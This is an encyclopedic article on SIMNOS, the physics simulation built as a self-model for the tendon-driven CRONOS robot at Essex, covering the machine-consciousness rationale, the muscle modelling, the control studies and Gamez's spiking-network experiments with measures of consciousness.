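# SIMNOS: the simulated body that served the CRONOS robot as a model of itself

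## Why the project wanted a robot with a model of itself, 2001 to 2006

SIMNOS was a computer simulation of CRONOS, a life-size robot torso with artificial bones, tendons and elastic muscles that Owen Holland's group built at the University of Essex in the mid-2000s. It computed the physics of the robot's body and the objects around it. Holland planned to put the simulation inside the robot's control system as the robot's model of itself, set in a model of its surroundings, so that CRONOS could try out an action before taking it. He also suspected that a machine organised this way might have some form of consciousness, and his funders backed the project as a study of machine consciousness.

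Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the project through its Adventure Fund for risky research (grant GR/S47946/01). *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004), an announcement in the trade journal *Industrial Robot*, gives the sum as £493,290 and the number of successful applications as 13 out of almost 700. Essex was to build the robot. At the University of Bristol, Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision, led the work on the parts of the robot's "brain" that would handle vision. *I think, therefore…* (Evans-Pughe, 2009), a magazine report on the project, also names his Bristol colleague Iain Gilchrist. The project started in 2004 and was to run for three years. A notice headed *CRONOS Project* gives its end as April 2007, while David Gamez, a doctoral student on the project, gives July 2007 in *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008).

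According to the announcement in Industrial Robot, the researchers planned to put the robot in a complex environment where it would have to imagine itself trying various actions before choosing the best one. They would also display what went on in its "brain" and search there for signs of consciousness. Holland warned that the risk of failure was high, but he expected the project to produce better vision systems and better robots whether or not anyone detected consciousness. The website of the successor project, ECCEROBOT, says CRONOS stands for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", a joke on the phrase "or near offer" that British sellers put in small ads.

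### Models for choosing actions

Holland started from the work of the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism carrying in its head a "small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions" could behave intelligently by consulting it. Craik's phrase doesn't specify what a model of one's own possible actions would consist of, and Holland devoted much of his thinking between 2001 and 2007 to that question.

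Holland first set out an answer with Rod Goodman, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, at a workshop near New York in May 2001. The Swartz Foundation's programme, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists both men among the organisers. Their talk, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, began from the observation that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the ones they think intelligent. In engineering, the most "intelligent" controllers are adaptive and predictive. They hold a model of the thing they control, use it to predict what a command will do, and correct the model as they go. Holland and Goodman suggested that something in the structure of such controllers might make consciousness possible.

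The engineering half of this argument is much firmer than the rest. People suspect consciousness in an animal partly because it acts intelligently, so they would tend to associate the two whether or not they were really connected. But Holland and Goodman offered the link between intelligence and consciousness as a reason to build a robot and investigate. They proposed starting with a simple robot that had a simple mission in a simple environment, then repeatedly making the environment harder and giving the robot more power to build and use models. Throughout, they would watch its internal workings for functions and malfunctions characteristic of consciousness. They expected the key stage to come when the robot's single model of the world split into two linked models, a *world model* representing its surroundings and a *self-model* representing its own body and what that body can do. They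 speculated that the self-model would be a conscious entity.

Holland's *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a journal issue on machine consciousness reports that the chair, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, ended the workshop by asking who would now answer yes to the question in the workshop's title. All hands but one went up. Nobody had asked at the start, so the vote doesn't show whether the talks changed any minds, but it suggests why a research council might have taken a proposal of this kind seriously two years later.

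In *Robots with internal models* (2003), Holland and Goodman introduced themselves as engineers who would like to build a conscious machine. They ran the first, easy stage of their procedure on a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot with rangefinders. According to Gamez, they programmed the robot to follow walls and avoid obstacles, and let it wander while an algorithm regularly sampled its sensor readings and motor commands. A robot following a wall keeps a roughly constant distance and speed, so many consecutive samples were alike. The algorithm grouped the samples into a small number of stable combinations, called concepts, and stored the robot's history compactly as a list of concepts with a count of how often each one repeated. Holland and Goodman could plot the movements and rangefinder readings in that list step by step to draw the map that the robot had in effect stored. They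 found that the model could control the robot accurately, cope with new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions, but they did not claim that the robot was conscious.

Each of the Khepera's concepts combined a feature of the surroundings with the robot's way of moving past it, so the robot had a useful model but no separate model of itself. The following year, in *The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Holland (2004) argued for separating the two. Many designers of embodied robots at the time distrusted internal models altogether and preferred machines that responded directly to what they sensed. Holland asked them to consider a robot with a complex mission in a changing, partly unknown and hostile environment, and concluded that it would probably need separate but interacting models of its body and of the world. In *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*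 (2007), he developed this into a reading of Craik, proposing that a model of the agent, interacting with a model of reality, might be the best way to represent the agent's possible actions.

Suppose a robot at a table has to pick up a cup that stands close to a glass. Its world model holds the position and size of the cup and the glass. Its self-model holds the lengths of its arm bones, the range of its joints and the effect of each muscle. The control system puts the simulated body at the simulated table and runs a first attempt, in which the forearm hits the glass. It runs a second with the elbow held higher, and the forearm misses the glass. The real arm moves only after this second attempt succeeds. Engineers use the term *forward model* for anything that takes an action as input and predicts its consequences, and here the world model and self-model together form one.

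Keeping the two models separate means that the robot has to revise only its world model if somebody moves the glass, and only its self-model if a tendon stretches. The split isn't strictly necessary, since a robot could also learn directly what tends to follow each command in each situation, more or less as the Khepera did. Holland claimed only that the split becomes likely as the world gets harder to deal with, which seems reasonable. The idea also goes beyond ordinary control engineering. The roboticist Alan Winfield points out in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) that the models in standard controllers cover the machine and certain outside disturbances but do not explicitly represent its environment.

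### The further premise about experience

The cup example concerns only behaviour, which an observer could test by counting the glasses the robot knocks over. Holland needed more than this to address consciousness, and he drew mainly on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio.

Metzinger contributed the idea of a *transparent model*, one that its user does not recognise as a model and so takes for reality. A person who reaches for a cup, for example, experiences the arm as her own and does not notice a representation of it. On Metzinger's theory, the experience of being a self arises in the same way, from a self-model that the system cannot recognise as a model. Damasio starts with a more basic process, the brain's monitoring of the body. *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008) summarises his "proto-self" as a preconscious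 process that continuously maps the organism's physical state and structure as it deals with its environment, and from which fuller forms of consciousness develop. Both accounts put a model of the agent's own body near the root of consciousness. Holland had arrived at such a model by asking what a robot needs in order to act well, and he found the coincidence suggestive. In *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* he wrote that the agent's internal model might be transparent in Metzinger's sense, and so might offer a useful analogue of a conscious entity. This claim is more cautious than the 2001 speculation that the self-model would actually be a conscious entity.

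Going from the analogue to real experience requires the further premise that a self-model that works this way is a subject of experience or produces one. Success with cups could not establish this, because the robot would clear the glass just as well if the premise were false. Gamez similarly distinguishes machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, such as imagination and internal models of the body, from machines that actually have experiences. He observes that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. He classed CRONOS as a project about cognition that was also concerned with experience.

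Transparency alone looks too easy to satisfy to support the premise. A robot that cannot mark its model as a model arguably meets the definition by default, and on that reading the small Khepera robot did too. By Gamez's count, Metzinger sets eleven constraints on conscious experience, so an argument based on his theory has to use much more of it than transparency.

Others rejected or doubted the premise. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees told Evans-Pughe that supercomputers simulate the weather in great detail but no one thinks the weather is in the computer. He asked why a computer running a model of consciousness should be expected to be conscious, though he did not rule it out. A Holland-style reply would be that some things, unlike rain, may consist entirely of the right kind of modelling, but this restates the premise without defending it. Joho the Blog's *Grant for Consciousness* (2003),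 an early post about the grant, called it a persistent metaphysical error to think that consciousness consists of an internal representation of the world, but gave no argument. If the post is right, it counts against the search for consciousness but not against the case for useful models.

### Why the robot needed a human-like body

In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) proposed, "for want of any better information", that a robot meant to develop a self-model of the kind that might support consciousness should have a body similar to a human one, since human consciousness is the only kind about which anyone has reliable information. Holland and Rob Knight, the designer who built CRONOS, counted about 70 major humanoid robot projects worldwide. Almost all had produced conventional machines with a human outline and stiff motors in the joints. A self-model of such a machine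 would describe a body that works quite unlike ours. Holland and Knight decided to start from scratch and coined the word *anthropomimetic* for a robot that copies the inner structure of the human body as well as its shape.

The reasoning is cautious, but it doesn't settle which similarities matter. Holland and Knight assumed that the mechanics of movement do. The review by Aleksander and colleagues describes a different view, held by the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, that the crucial fact about a living body is that it builds and maintains itself, which no arrangement of plastic bones can do. Holland had a different doubt. In the abstract of a talk at NASA, *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?*, Holland (2006) noted that the project would study a single robot with no language and no encounters with people or other robots, and he asked whether it could ever reach a consciousness intelligible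 to us.

Holland and Knight copied the human skeleton at life size in a plastic that softens at 60 degrees Celsius, which let them mould each bone by hand and form sockets around metal balls. For muscles they used electric screwdriver motors and gearboxes. Each motor winds in a strong, stretch-free line attached to an elastic cord, which pulls on the bone. Like a real muscle, this arrangement can pull but not push, and it gives under load. The robot has a single central eye, which makes image processing far simpler. The builders defended this choice by arguing that around 20% of people do not fuse the images from their two eyes and still see within the normal range. In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) gives the figure as 2 to 4%.

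The 2006 version, with one arm fitted, had 28 powered degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is normally one independent way a body can move, but the builders counted each motor or servo in their table, so bending and straightening the elbow count as two. They listed 3 for the eye, 6 for the head and neck, 7 for the shoulder, 2 for the elbow, 4 for the wrist, 1 for the hand and 5 for the waist.

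When someone pushes the robot's arm down, the elbow bends, the shoulder shifts and the spine twists, because the elastic cords pass the force through the whole skeleton. The robot's own movements spread in the same way. Holland and Knight found that driving a single motor, even jerkily, produced what looked like a fluid movement of the whole body, and they called this effect "passive coordination". It also made vision harder, because the slightest change of load could shake the head, and the eye with it.

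The most important observation for the self-model came when the researchers had the robot repeat a movement while holding a weight. They ran the command open loop, with no sensor readings to correct it along the way. The movement looked just as natural as before, but the arm followed a different path and stopped in a different place. The robot at the table might therefore hit the glass when lifting a full cup, even if the same command had cleared it with an empty one.

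Holland and Knight thought that a controller that only reacted to errors was unlikely to succeed, and that almost any movement would need feedforward compensation, in which the controller predicts the effect of the load and cancels it beforehand. The observation supports the need to take account of the load, since it shows that a fixed command fails when the load changes, but it is weaker evidence that reacting to errors would not be enough. They gave no measurements of how far the arm strayed and did not report trying a feedback controller, so that claim rests on their judgement of a slack and springy body. The judgement is plausible, because by the time such a body registers an error, the disturbance has already reached the spine and the head.

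Holland had wanted a human-like body so that the robot's self-model would be human-like, but the body turned out to need a forward model just to move accurately, because feedforward control requires one. Gamez also saw a link to consciousness, because the philosopher Rick Grush and the biologist Holk Cruse had both proposed that the nervous system's use of forward models is one of the key factors underlying it. That proposal again depends on a premise about experience, but the robot urgently needed prediction whether or not the premise is true. Holland and Knight called designing a feedforward controller "somewhat daunting" and admitted that they were no closer to solving the robot's control problems than when they began.

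## Building SIMNOS and learning to control it, 2005 to 2007

Holland, Knight and Richard Newcombe, a computer scientist at Essex, built SIMNOS, according to Gamez, to test Holland's ideas about internal models and consciousness and to develop controllers for CRONOS faster. SIMNOS only had to behave like the robot to help with controllers, but testing Holland's ideas also required the robot to use SIMNOS. Its control system had to set up the simulated scene from what the eye saw, run the simulation and act on the result. When the project's funding ended in 2007, the simulator worked and the group had used it to study control, but the robot was apparently not yet using it as a model of itself.

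### What the simulation computed

Holland's group used PhysX, a physics engine that the company Ageia made for computer games. A physics engine is a program that works out how solid objects move and collide. It stores the shape, mass, position, orientation and velocity of every object and moves time forward in short steps. At each step it adds up the forces on each object, such as gravity and the pull of springs. It checks which objects touch, and finds the forces that stop them passing through each other and that hold jointed parts together. Then it updates the velocities and positions. In the simplest scheme, an object of mass *m* under a total force *F* changes over a time step *h* like this:

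$$v_{new} = v + \frac{F}{m}h, \qquad x_{new} = x + v_{new}h$$

Rotation follows similar equations, and the engine repeats the whole calculation for as long as the simulation runs.

The objects in SIMNOS included the robot's own bones. The builders gave each part the size and mass of its counterpart in CRONOS but simplified the shapes where they could, so that a detailed bone became a cylinder with the same dimensions and distribution of mass. This has little effect on how the parts swing and fall, because a rigid body's response to a force depends on its mass and how that mass is distributed. It may affect the joints more. Holland and Knight had pointed out that a tendon often slides over the surface of a bone, and that where it attaches can determine how its leverage changes as the joint moves.

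For the muscles, the builders connected springs to matching points on the simulated skeleton. A damped spring of length *L* pulls with a force

$$T = k(L - L_0) + c\,\frac{dL}{dt}$$

where *L₀* is its resting length, *k* its stiffness and *c* its damping. In the real robot, a motor contracts a muscle by winding in line, which in effect shortens *L₀*. Damping decides what happens next. A mass *m* on a spring overshoots and swings back and forth before settling if *c*² is less than 4*km*, and CRONOS did this slightly. The builders added just enough damping to SIMNOS to reproduce it. Gamez gives no values for the stiffness or the damping.

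SIMNOS had 41 muscles. At each time step it output four numbers per muscle, 164 in all, giving the muscle's length and the control values last sent to that muscle. It also output 25 joint angles, covering the head, the trunk and each hand, arm and shoulder. The 2006 version of CRONOS had only one arm, so for a time the simulated body was more complete than the real one.

The builders could give SIMNOS one eye or two, and the program drew a continuous stream of images of the simulated scene from the eye's position. *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination* (Marques, Knight and colleagues, 2008) explains that a forward model of CRONOS had to predict the consequences of a motor command accurately and express them in the terms of the robot's senses. The physics simulation made the prediction, and the images put the result in a form that the robot's visual system could examine as it would a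 view of the real table. Without the images, somebody would have had to write a separate program to extract the outcome from a list of coordinates.

### Speed and accuracy

The builders tested the speed of SIMNOS by fixing the robot to a table, setting every muscle to a random state and computing all the sensory and motor data. They then ran 3,000 time steps, dropping a new sphere onto the table at each one, so that the spheres piled up and hit each other and the robot. With 300 objects and full graphics, the simulation ran in "soft" real time for time steps longer than a fiftieth of a second. "Soft" means that it kept pace with the clock but did not guarantee that every step would finish on time. Gamez also writes that the engine could handle thousands of complex objects in real time on a standard personal computer, but the test of SIMNOS supports a figure in the hundreds.

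A longer step gives the computer more time to finish each update, but it is riskier for a body full of springs because each spring moves through more of its swing between updates. With a step of a fiftieth of a second, the simple scheme above becomes unstable if any spring would naturally vibrate more than about 16 times a second. Commercial engines use more stable methods but face the same trade-off.

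Real-time simulation was fast enough for testing a controller but rather slow for imagining actions, since a robot that imagined ten three-second reaches one after another would stand still for half a minute before moving. Gamez expected cheap add-on hardware for physics calculations to make SIMNOS much faster.

Gamez reports that SIMNOS moved much like CRONOS, with the same fluidity and the same sharing of loads across the body. It also showed the "passive coordination" that Holland and Knight had noticed in the robot, where driving one motor moves the whole skeleton. This is decent evidence that the builders modelled the robot's structure correctly, because this coordination came from the arrangement of bones and springs without being programmed.

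But it is an impression of how the two bodies moved, and Gamez gives no figure for how far apart the real and simulated hands ended up after the same command. A robot needs that figure to choose between two ways past a glass. His claim that relying on physics "guarantees accuracy at all scales" is too strong, because a physics engine can make a simulated arm obey the laws of mechanics but can't supply the right stiffness for a rubber cord. Roboticists call this problem the "reality gap", which Winfield's *Robots with internal models* explains as the gap between real sensors and motors and their idealised versions in simulation.

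### Getting the real table into the simulated world

To rehearse a reach across a table, SIMNOS needed models of the objects on it. The simulator could hold simple geometric solids or more complicated shapes made of triangles, and users could import objects from 3D design programs such as Maya and Blender. Engineers could add these objects by hand, but Holland wanted the robot to add them itself, based on what it saw.

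The plan was to apply simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) to the images from CRONOS's eye. A SLAM program follows distinctive points from one image to the next as the camera moves. Near points shift more than distant ones, so the program can estimate where the points are and how the camera has moved, and it uses each estimate to improve the other. The method suited CRONOS because the robot had a single eye and could not compare two views taken at the same moment. The results would continually update SIMNOS and its simulated surroundings.

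SLAM alone would not have been enough. A single moving camera recovers the layout of a scene but not its absolute size, unless the program has the size of something in view or the distance the camera moved. SLAM would also have produced only a set of points on the front of an object such as a cup, whereas the physics engine needs a closed shape with a weight. Weight was important because the robot's arm took a different path when it held a load. A practical shortcut would have been to model the likely objects in advance and use vision only to find their positions.

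In 2006 the robot already had a colour webcam of 640 by 480 pixels with a 25-degree field of view. The first stage of image processing imitated the human eye by keeping detail in the centre and discarding it towards the edges. Holland and Knight were about to fit a better camera with a 90-degree view, and Gamez's thesis describes that camera as installed.

The link from the images to the simulation took longer. In his review of the field, submitted in January 2007, Gamez lists CRONOS and SIMNOS as complete but describes SLAM, the updating of SIMNOS and the imagining of actions as still to come. In his thesis a year later, he writes that SIMNOS "is being employed" as an internal model, while SLAM "will be applied". In an article published in February 2009, Holland told Evans-Pughe that most of the project had gone on infrastructure, including the robot, the internal model, and a way for the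 robot to look at the world and put things into the model. He said they had "only just reached that stage a year after the official end of the project". So the link was probably not working in 2007, and some version of it was working in 2008, though Holland did not say whether that version used SLAM.

### Holding an arm still under a changing load

SIMNOS was useful for studying control well before it was connected to the robot's vision. In 2007 Hugo Gravato Marques, another doctoral student at Essex, and his co-authors Newcombe and Holland published a preliminary study of the control problem that they had run entirely in the simulation.

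Most humanoid robots avoid the problem by having fewer joints than a person and stiff motors that hold each joint where the controller puts it. In an elastic body, a motor sets the position of only one end of a spring, so the arm's position also depends on the load. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose the forearm is horizontal, the hand is 32 centimetres from the elbow, and the muscle's cord pulls on the bone 4 centimetres from the elbow. A 250-gram cup of tea presses down on the hand with about 2.5 newtons. Because the cord has an eighth of the hand's leverage, its tension has to rise by about 20 newtons. If its stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, it stretches by 1 centimetre, and the hand drops by about 8 centimetres even though the motor has not moved.

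Marques, Newcombe and Holland had the simulated arm hold a posture, changed the load, and looked at two effects. The transient effect is what the arm does while it adjusts, such as bouncing. The steady-state effect is how far from the intended posture it comes to rest, which was 8 centimetres in the example.

The researchers began with two simple feedforward methods, which set the muscle commands in advance and don't correct them from sensor readings. Then they added a feedback controller, which measures the error and acts to reduce it. This considerably reduced the steady-state error, but the arm still oscillated after the load changed. A feedback controller can keep winding in line until the hand is back at the right height, but its corrections come late and can make an elastic arm swing. Finally, they combined feedback with a feedforward element that limited the speed of the movement.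 The arm then changed posture smoothly and fairly accurately, as long as the load stayed constant.

The study gives some support to Holland and Knight's earlier judgement that a controller that only reacted to errors was unlikely to succeed. Feedback corrected most of the steady-state error, which is better than their judgement might suggest, but the speed of movements also had to be limited to avoid the bouncing. Limiting speed is much simpler than the load-predicting control Holland and Knight had thought necessary, because it requires no information about the load.

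The successful method was for constant loads, but a robot that picks up a cup changes its load in the middle of the movement. The researchers also used SIMNOS as a substitute for CRONOS in the tests, so the result applies to the real robot only as far as the simulation matched it. Holland had intended a controller to use SIMNOS to predict what would happen next, but no controller did so here.

### The self in the simulation

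Holland, Knight and Newcombe set out that larger ambition in *The Role of the Self Process in Embodied Machine Consciousness*, a chapter in *Artificial Consciousness* (2007), edited by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti. In their review of the collection, Aleksander and colleagues summarise the chapter's argument as follows. Every agent has a mission, which for living things is reproduction. Simple organisms manage with fixed responses to stimuli. More flexible ones also take account of things they cannot currently sense. The most flexible imagine the world as it might be, and for this they need models of themselves and their environment, which they run together in repeated simulations.

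On this account, consciousness is an emergent property of the agent's representations of itself. The model of the agent interacts with the model of the environment, takes it to be the real environment and is conscious of it. SIMNOS was meant to supply both models for CRONOS. The chapter did not claim that the system was conscious, but suggested that a more complete version might be.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "interacts with" to "is conscious of". The simulated arm in SIMNOS interacts with the simulated table whenever the physics engine computes a collision between them, but few people would conclude that the arm is aware of the table. The reviewers expected the chapter to encourage supporters of machine consciousness and leave sceptics unconvinced, which seems right.

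In *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, published the same year, Holland claimed only an analogue of a conscious entity. He also described the project's progress more precisely, writing in the abstract that the project had built a robot "provided with an internal model of itself and of the world" and that it would be possible to study how it worked "when the system is completed".

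"Provided with" probably overstates what had been achieved by early 2007. SIMNOS could match CRONOS perfectly without being the robot's model of anything, just as a flight simulator can match an aeroplane without being part of its autopilot. It would become a self-model once the robot's control system kept it up to date and acted on its predictions. Gamez's use of the future tense in the same months suggests that this had not yet happened. Winfield reports that Vaughan and Zuluaga had already demonstrated another robot in 2006 that planned its movements by simulating itself and its environment, which let it avoid unsafe actions.

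### A self-model that engineers built

Even with the connection completed, SIMNOS would not have met one early aim of the project. Holland and Knight wrote in 2006 that the project's central idea was to build a robot that could *develop* a self-model, but CRONOS did not develop one. Its builders knew how they had constructed it, and they wrote the sizes, masses and muscle attachments into SIMNOS themselves.

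In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues described a robot that shows the alternative. Winfield describes it as a four-legged machine, rather like a starfish, that used an internal simulation to learn the shape of its own body and how to control it. When it was damaged, it learned its new shape and recovered. A robot can learn its shape by making a movement, comparing its sensor readings with what various candidate bodies would have produced, and keeping and refining the candidates that fit best. Bongard's robot could work out how to walk with a damaged leg, but it modelled only itself, not its surroundings, so it could not have rehearsed a reach past a glass.

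There is still a good case for starting with a hand-built model. CRONOS would have had far more to infer. If each of SIMNOS's 41 muscles needs three coordinates for each of its two attachment points, plus a resting length, a stiffness and a damping value, that makes 369 unknown numbers, not counting the masses of the bones. The engineers could measure many of these directly. A model of known quality also lets researchers study how the robot uses it, whereas if a robot with a learned model chooses badly, the fault may lie in either the model or its use. And Craik's argument for internal models requires only that the model predict well, wherever it came from.

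A hand-built model becomes inaccurate when the body changes, as when shock cord ages or someone replaces a hand-moulded plastic bone. A robot that learns its own model can notice that its predictions are wrong and revise them, but with SIMNOS an engineer had to find the change and enter new values. Building the model by hand matters more for Holland's larger project than for moving cups. He had chosen a human-like body in the hope that the robot would form a human-like model of it, but by building SIMNOS themselves, the engineers decided in advance what the robot would represent about its body and in what form.

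Winfield notes that a robot could use feedback from its real actions to calibrate its internal model. As a compromise, then, engineers could supply the skeleton and the layout of the muscles, and the robot could adjust the stiffness and damping to fit its own movements. Holland expected much more work than calibration. He told Evans-Pughe that even with CRONOS moving freely and SIMNOS running inside its control system, there would be "another mountain of engineering work" on the structures that make up "SIMNOS' internal ideas of itself".

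## A neural network in the simulated body, 2006 to 2008

Holland planned for a control system to consult the simulated body as a model, but Gamez, whose doctoral thesis appeared in 2008, controlled the simulated body itself. He connected SIMNOS to a spiking neural network, one whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, and the network turned SIMNOS's eye towards a red cube and away from a blue one. The network could also rehearse eye movements, using its own connections rather than running SIMNOS ahead of time. Gamez then used the network to test a method of predicting which parts of a machine are conscious if a given theory of consciousness is true. He also wanted to run the network on CRONOS, but the software interface to the real robot was not ready in time.

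### Turning sensor readings into pulses

Gamez wrote his own simulator, SpikeStream, because the existing ones were not designed to exchange data with a robot, and most ran for a fixed period and then stopped. SpikeStream can handle up to 100,000 neurons. Each neuron has a voltage, which an arriving pulse raises or lowers by the strength, or weight, of the connection. The effect then fades. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse, resets to zero and does not respond to input for a millisecond.

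SpikeStream needed at least 14 seconds to compute one second of activity in a test network of 4,000 neurons, while NEST, an established simulator, could do it in one. This slowness did not disrupt the link to SIMNOS, because the two programs exchanged pulses at every time step and neither started the next step until both had finished.

Newcombe devised the translation between numbers and pulses. He scaled each sensor reading, such as the length of a muscle, to a value *v* between 0 and 1 and assigned it a row of *N* receptors. Each receptor has a preferred value *μₙ*, and these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. At each time step a receptor fires with a probability that falls as *v* moves away from its preferred value. Leaving out a factor that sets the maximum firing rate, the probability is

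$$p_n = e^{-(v-\mu_n)^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{3(N-1)}$$

With five receptors, the preferred values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A reading of 0.375 is halfway between 0.25 and 0.5, so the neurons with those preferred values each fire on about a third of the steps, and the others almost never fire. To turn pulses back into a muscle command, the program averages the preferred values, weighting each by how often its neuron fired over a short window. If only the neurons for 0.25 and 0.5 fire, and they fire equally often, the average is 0.375 again. One stray pulse changes the average only slightly.

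Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues (2017), in *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework*, discuss this link as a forerunner of their own system for connecting simulated brains to simulated robots. They object that such links worked only with particular robots and did not let users write their own translation. Fidjeland, Gamez and colleagues (2013) had already solved the speed problem in *Three tools for the real-time simulation of embodied spiking neural networks*. They paired a later SpikeStream with a faster simulator that could run tens of thousands of neurons in real time, and with a library for connecting them to robots such as the humanoid iCub.

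### How the network chose where to look

Gamez placed SIMNOS in front of a red cube and a blue cube, so close that the eye could see only one at a time. He fixed the head and body in place, so the elastic muscles and passive coordination that made SIMNOS a good copy of CRONOS played no part in the experiment. The network received red and blue visual data but no readings from muscles or joints. Its commands could pan the eye to five positions and tilt it to five, giving 25 possible directions.

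The network had 17,544 neurons and 698,625 connections. Gamez named some of its ten layers after brain areas or mental functions, but he intended the names only as a loose guide to what the layers do.

| Layer | Neurons | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Input | 8,192 | Receives red and blue visual data in separate halves |
| Red Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Combines red input with eye commands |
| Blue Sensorimotor | 4,096 | Combines blue input with eye commands |
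| Emotion | 25 | Red starts its activity and blue stops it |
| Inhibition | 25 | Blocks Vision Input and Motor Output when active |
| Motor Cortex | 400 | Selects an eye direction at random and holds it for a while |
| Motor Integration | 25 | Represents each eye direction with one neuron |
| Eye Pan | 5 | Passes on the horizontal part of the command |
| Eye Tilt | 5 | Passes on the vertical part of the command |
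| Motor Output | 675 | Sends commands to SIMNOS's muscles |

Training took 50,000 one-millisecond steps, with Inhibition disconnected. Random activity in Motor Cortex moved the eye. Each command also travelled to the two sensorimotor layers along connections with a delay of 11 steps, so it arrived with the view that the movement had produced. A learning rule strengthened the connections carrying the command to sensorimotor neurons that were active at that moment and weakened those to inactive ones. After training, a command alone could excite the neurons that the cube would excite if the eye actually moved.

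The network had in effect learned a tiny forward model that predicted only patches of colour for 25 eye directions. It learned this model from the body's own movements, whereas engineers had typed the robot's dimensions into SIMNOS.

With Inhibition reconnected, the eye wandered until a blue object came into view. Activity in Blue Sensorimotor then shut down Emotion, which had been suppressing Inhibition. Inhibition became active and cut the network off from the eye's images and muscles. Motor Cortex continued to select directions, but each command now produced only a predicted view. When a predicted view contained red, Emotion became active again and suppressed Inhibition, and the command that had produced the prediction reached the eye.

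Gamez recorded one such episode in detail. A blue object appeared at step 13,503, and Inhibition came on after step 13,520. The network produced a blue prediction at step 13,745 and a red one at step 13,945, and the eye was receiving real red input by step 13,966. This search took a little over 400 milliseconds of simulated time, but searches often took more than five seconds because Motor Cortex selected directions at random.

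Gamez compared the predictions with the real views by eye and found them reasonably close, but the predicted patches were often too large, and sometimes several appeared at once. He also measured behaviour in five pairs of runs, each run lasting 100 simulated seconds. Each pair consisted of one run of the untrained network with Emotion and Inhibition disabled and one run of the complete trained network. Activity in the blue half of Vision Input fell substantially when the rehearsal circuit was working.

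The measurement overstates how well the circuit works, because part of the fall occurs during rehearsal, when Inhibition silences Vision Input while the eye still points at the blue cube. Gamez doubted that the network did better than a simple reflex that moved the eye in a random new direction whenever it saw blue. He expected rehearsal to have an advantage when there were many blue objects, since a random movement would then often land on another one, but he did not test this.

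### From a theory to a prediction

To predict conscious states, Gamez turned a theory's criteria for consciousness into quantities that a program could calculate, and measured them in the network. He counted each firing of a neuron as a mental state. He then recorded the network's activity and marked which of the firing neurons met the criteria at each time step. A file for each step listed those neurons, what they represented and their classification under each theory.

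To find out what a neuron represented, he took a layer whose meaning he knew, such as Vision Input, and fired a random 20% of its neurons at each of about 10,000 steps. He then calculated the mutual information between that layer's neurons and those further inside the network. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one neuron's firing from another's, and its maximum at that firing rate is 0.72 bits. The sensorimotor layers shared close to the maximum with Vision Input, and also shared information with the eye commands sent 12 steps earlier.

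Gamez applied the theory of Igor Aleksander, an engineer who lists five mechanisms, or axioms, as the minimum for consciousness: depiction, imagination, attention, volition and emotion. The most important is depiction, which requires cells that combine sensory input with the position of the muscles to represent something as out there in the world. Gamez scored each neuron by its mutual information with vision or with eye commands, whichever was smaller, since a neuron that responds strongly to only one of them does not depict anything. Only Red Sensorimotor and Blue Sensorimotor qualified. Gamez had designed the network around Aleksander's axioms, so the result mainly confirms that he had built what he intended.

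### Information integration

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed that consciousness corresponds to a system's capacity to integrate information, which he measured with a quantity called Φ (phi). To calculate it for a group of neurons, divide the group into two parts, *A* and *B*. Make *A* fire in every possible pattern at random and measure how much information *B*'s response carries about *A*. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two results to get the effective information between the parts:

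$$EI(A \leftrightarrow B) = EI(A \rightarrow B) + EI(B \rightarrow A)$$

Calculating Φ requires repeating this for every way of cutting the group in two. Φ is the effective information across the weakest cut, where cuts are compared after adjusting for the size of the parts. If a group consists of two halves with no connections between them, its Φ is zero however active each half is. A high Φ means that every cut would separate parts that strongly affect each other. In the 2004 version of the theory, the conscious part of a system is the "main complex", the group with the highest Φ, and the value of Φ gives the amount of consciousness. Tononi and his colleagues have since revised the theory substantially.

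Gamez estimated that trying every group and every cut in a network of this size would take about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years on his computers. He and Newcombe instead started with single neurons and added connected ones, keeping an addition only if Φ went up. On the small example networks that Tononi and his colleague Olaf Sporns had published, this method found the most integrated group each neuron belonged to. On the full network, Gamez also had to limit the size of the groups and the number of cuts he tried, and trying fewer cuts tends to overestimate Φ.

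Gamez found a main complex of 91 neurons with a Φ of 103. It contained all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few neurons from other layers. In most of the network, each neuron's highest-Φ group had a Φ between about 58 and 103. Many of these groups overlapped, so he thought it somewhat arbitrary to call just one of them conscious. Some groups had also already reached a Φ of 129 when he stopped expanding them at his size limit. If that figure was right, the real main complex was a different group with a higher Φ.

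Taken at face value, the result means that on Tononi's theory the network would have been conscious during the recorded episode without being conscious of anything. The only neurons of the main complex that fired were in Emotion and Inhibition, and none of them shared enough information with vision or eye commands to count as representing anything.

### Metzinger's constraints

In Metzinger's theory, three of the eleven constraints are enough for a minimal form of consciousness. The content must belong to a single coherent model of the world, appear within a present moment, and be transparent, meaning that it is not recognised as a model. Gamez used Φ to measure coherence. To test for a present moment, he checked whether a neuron's most integrated group included a layer with feedback connections, which can sustain activity over time. He left out transparency because he had no way to measure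 it, and argued that there was no reason to think the network was less transparent than a brain.

Almost every neuron passed. That makes the criterion look too loose, and it omits the very idea that had drawn Holland to Metzinger.

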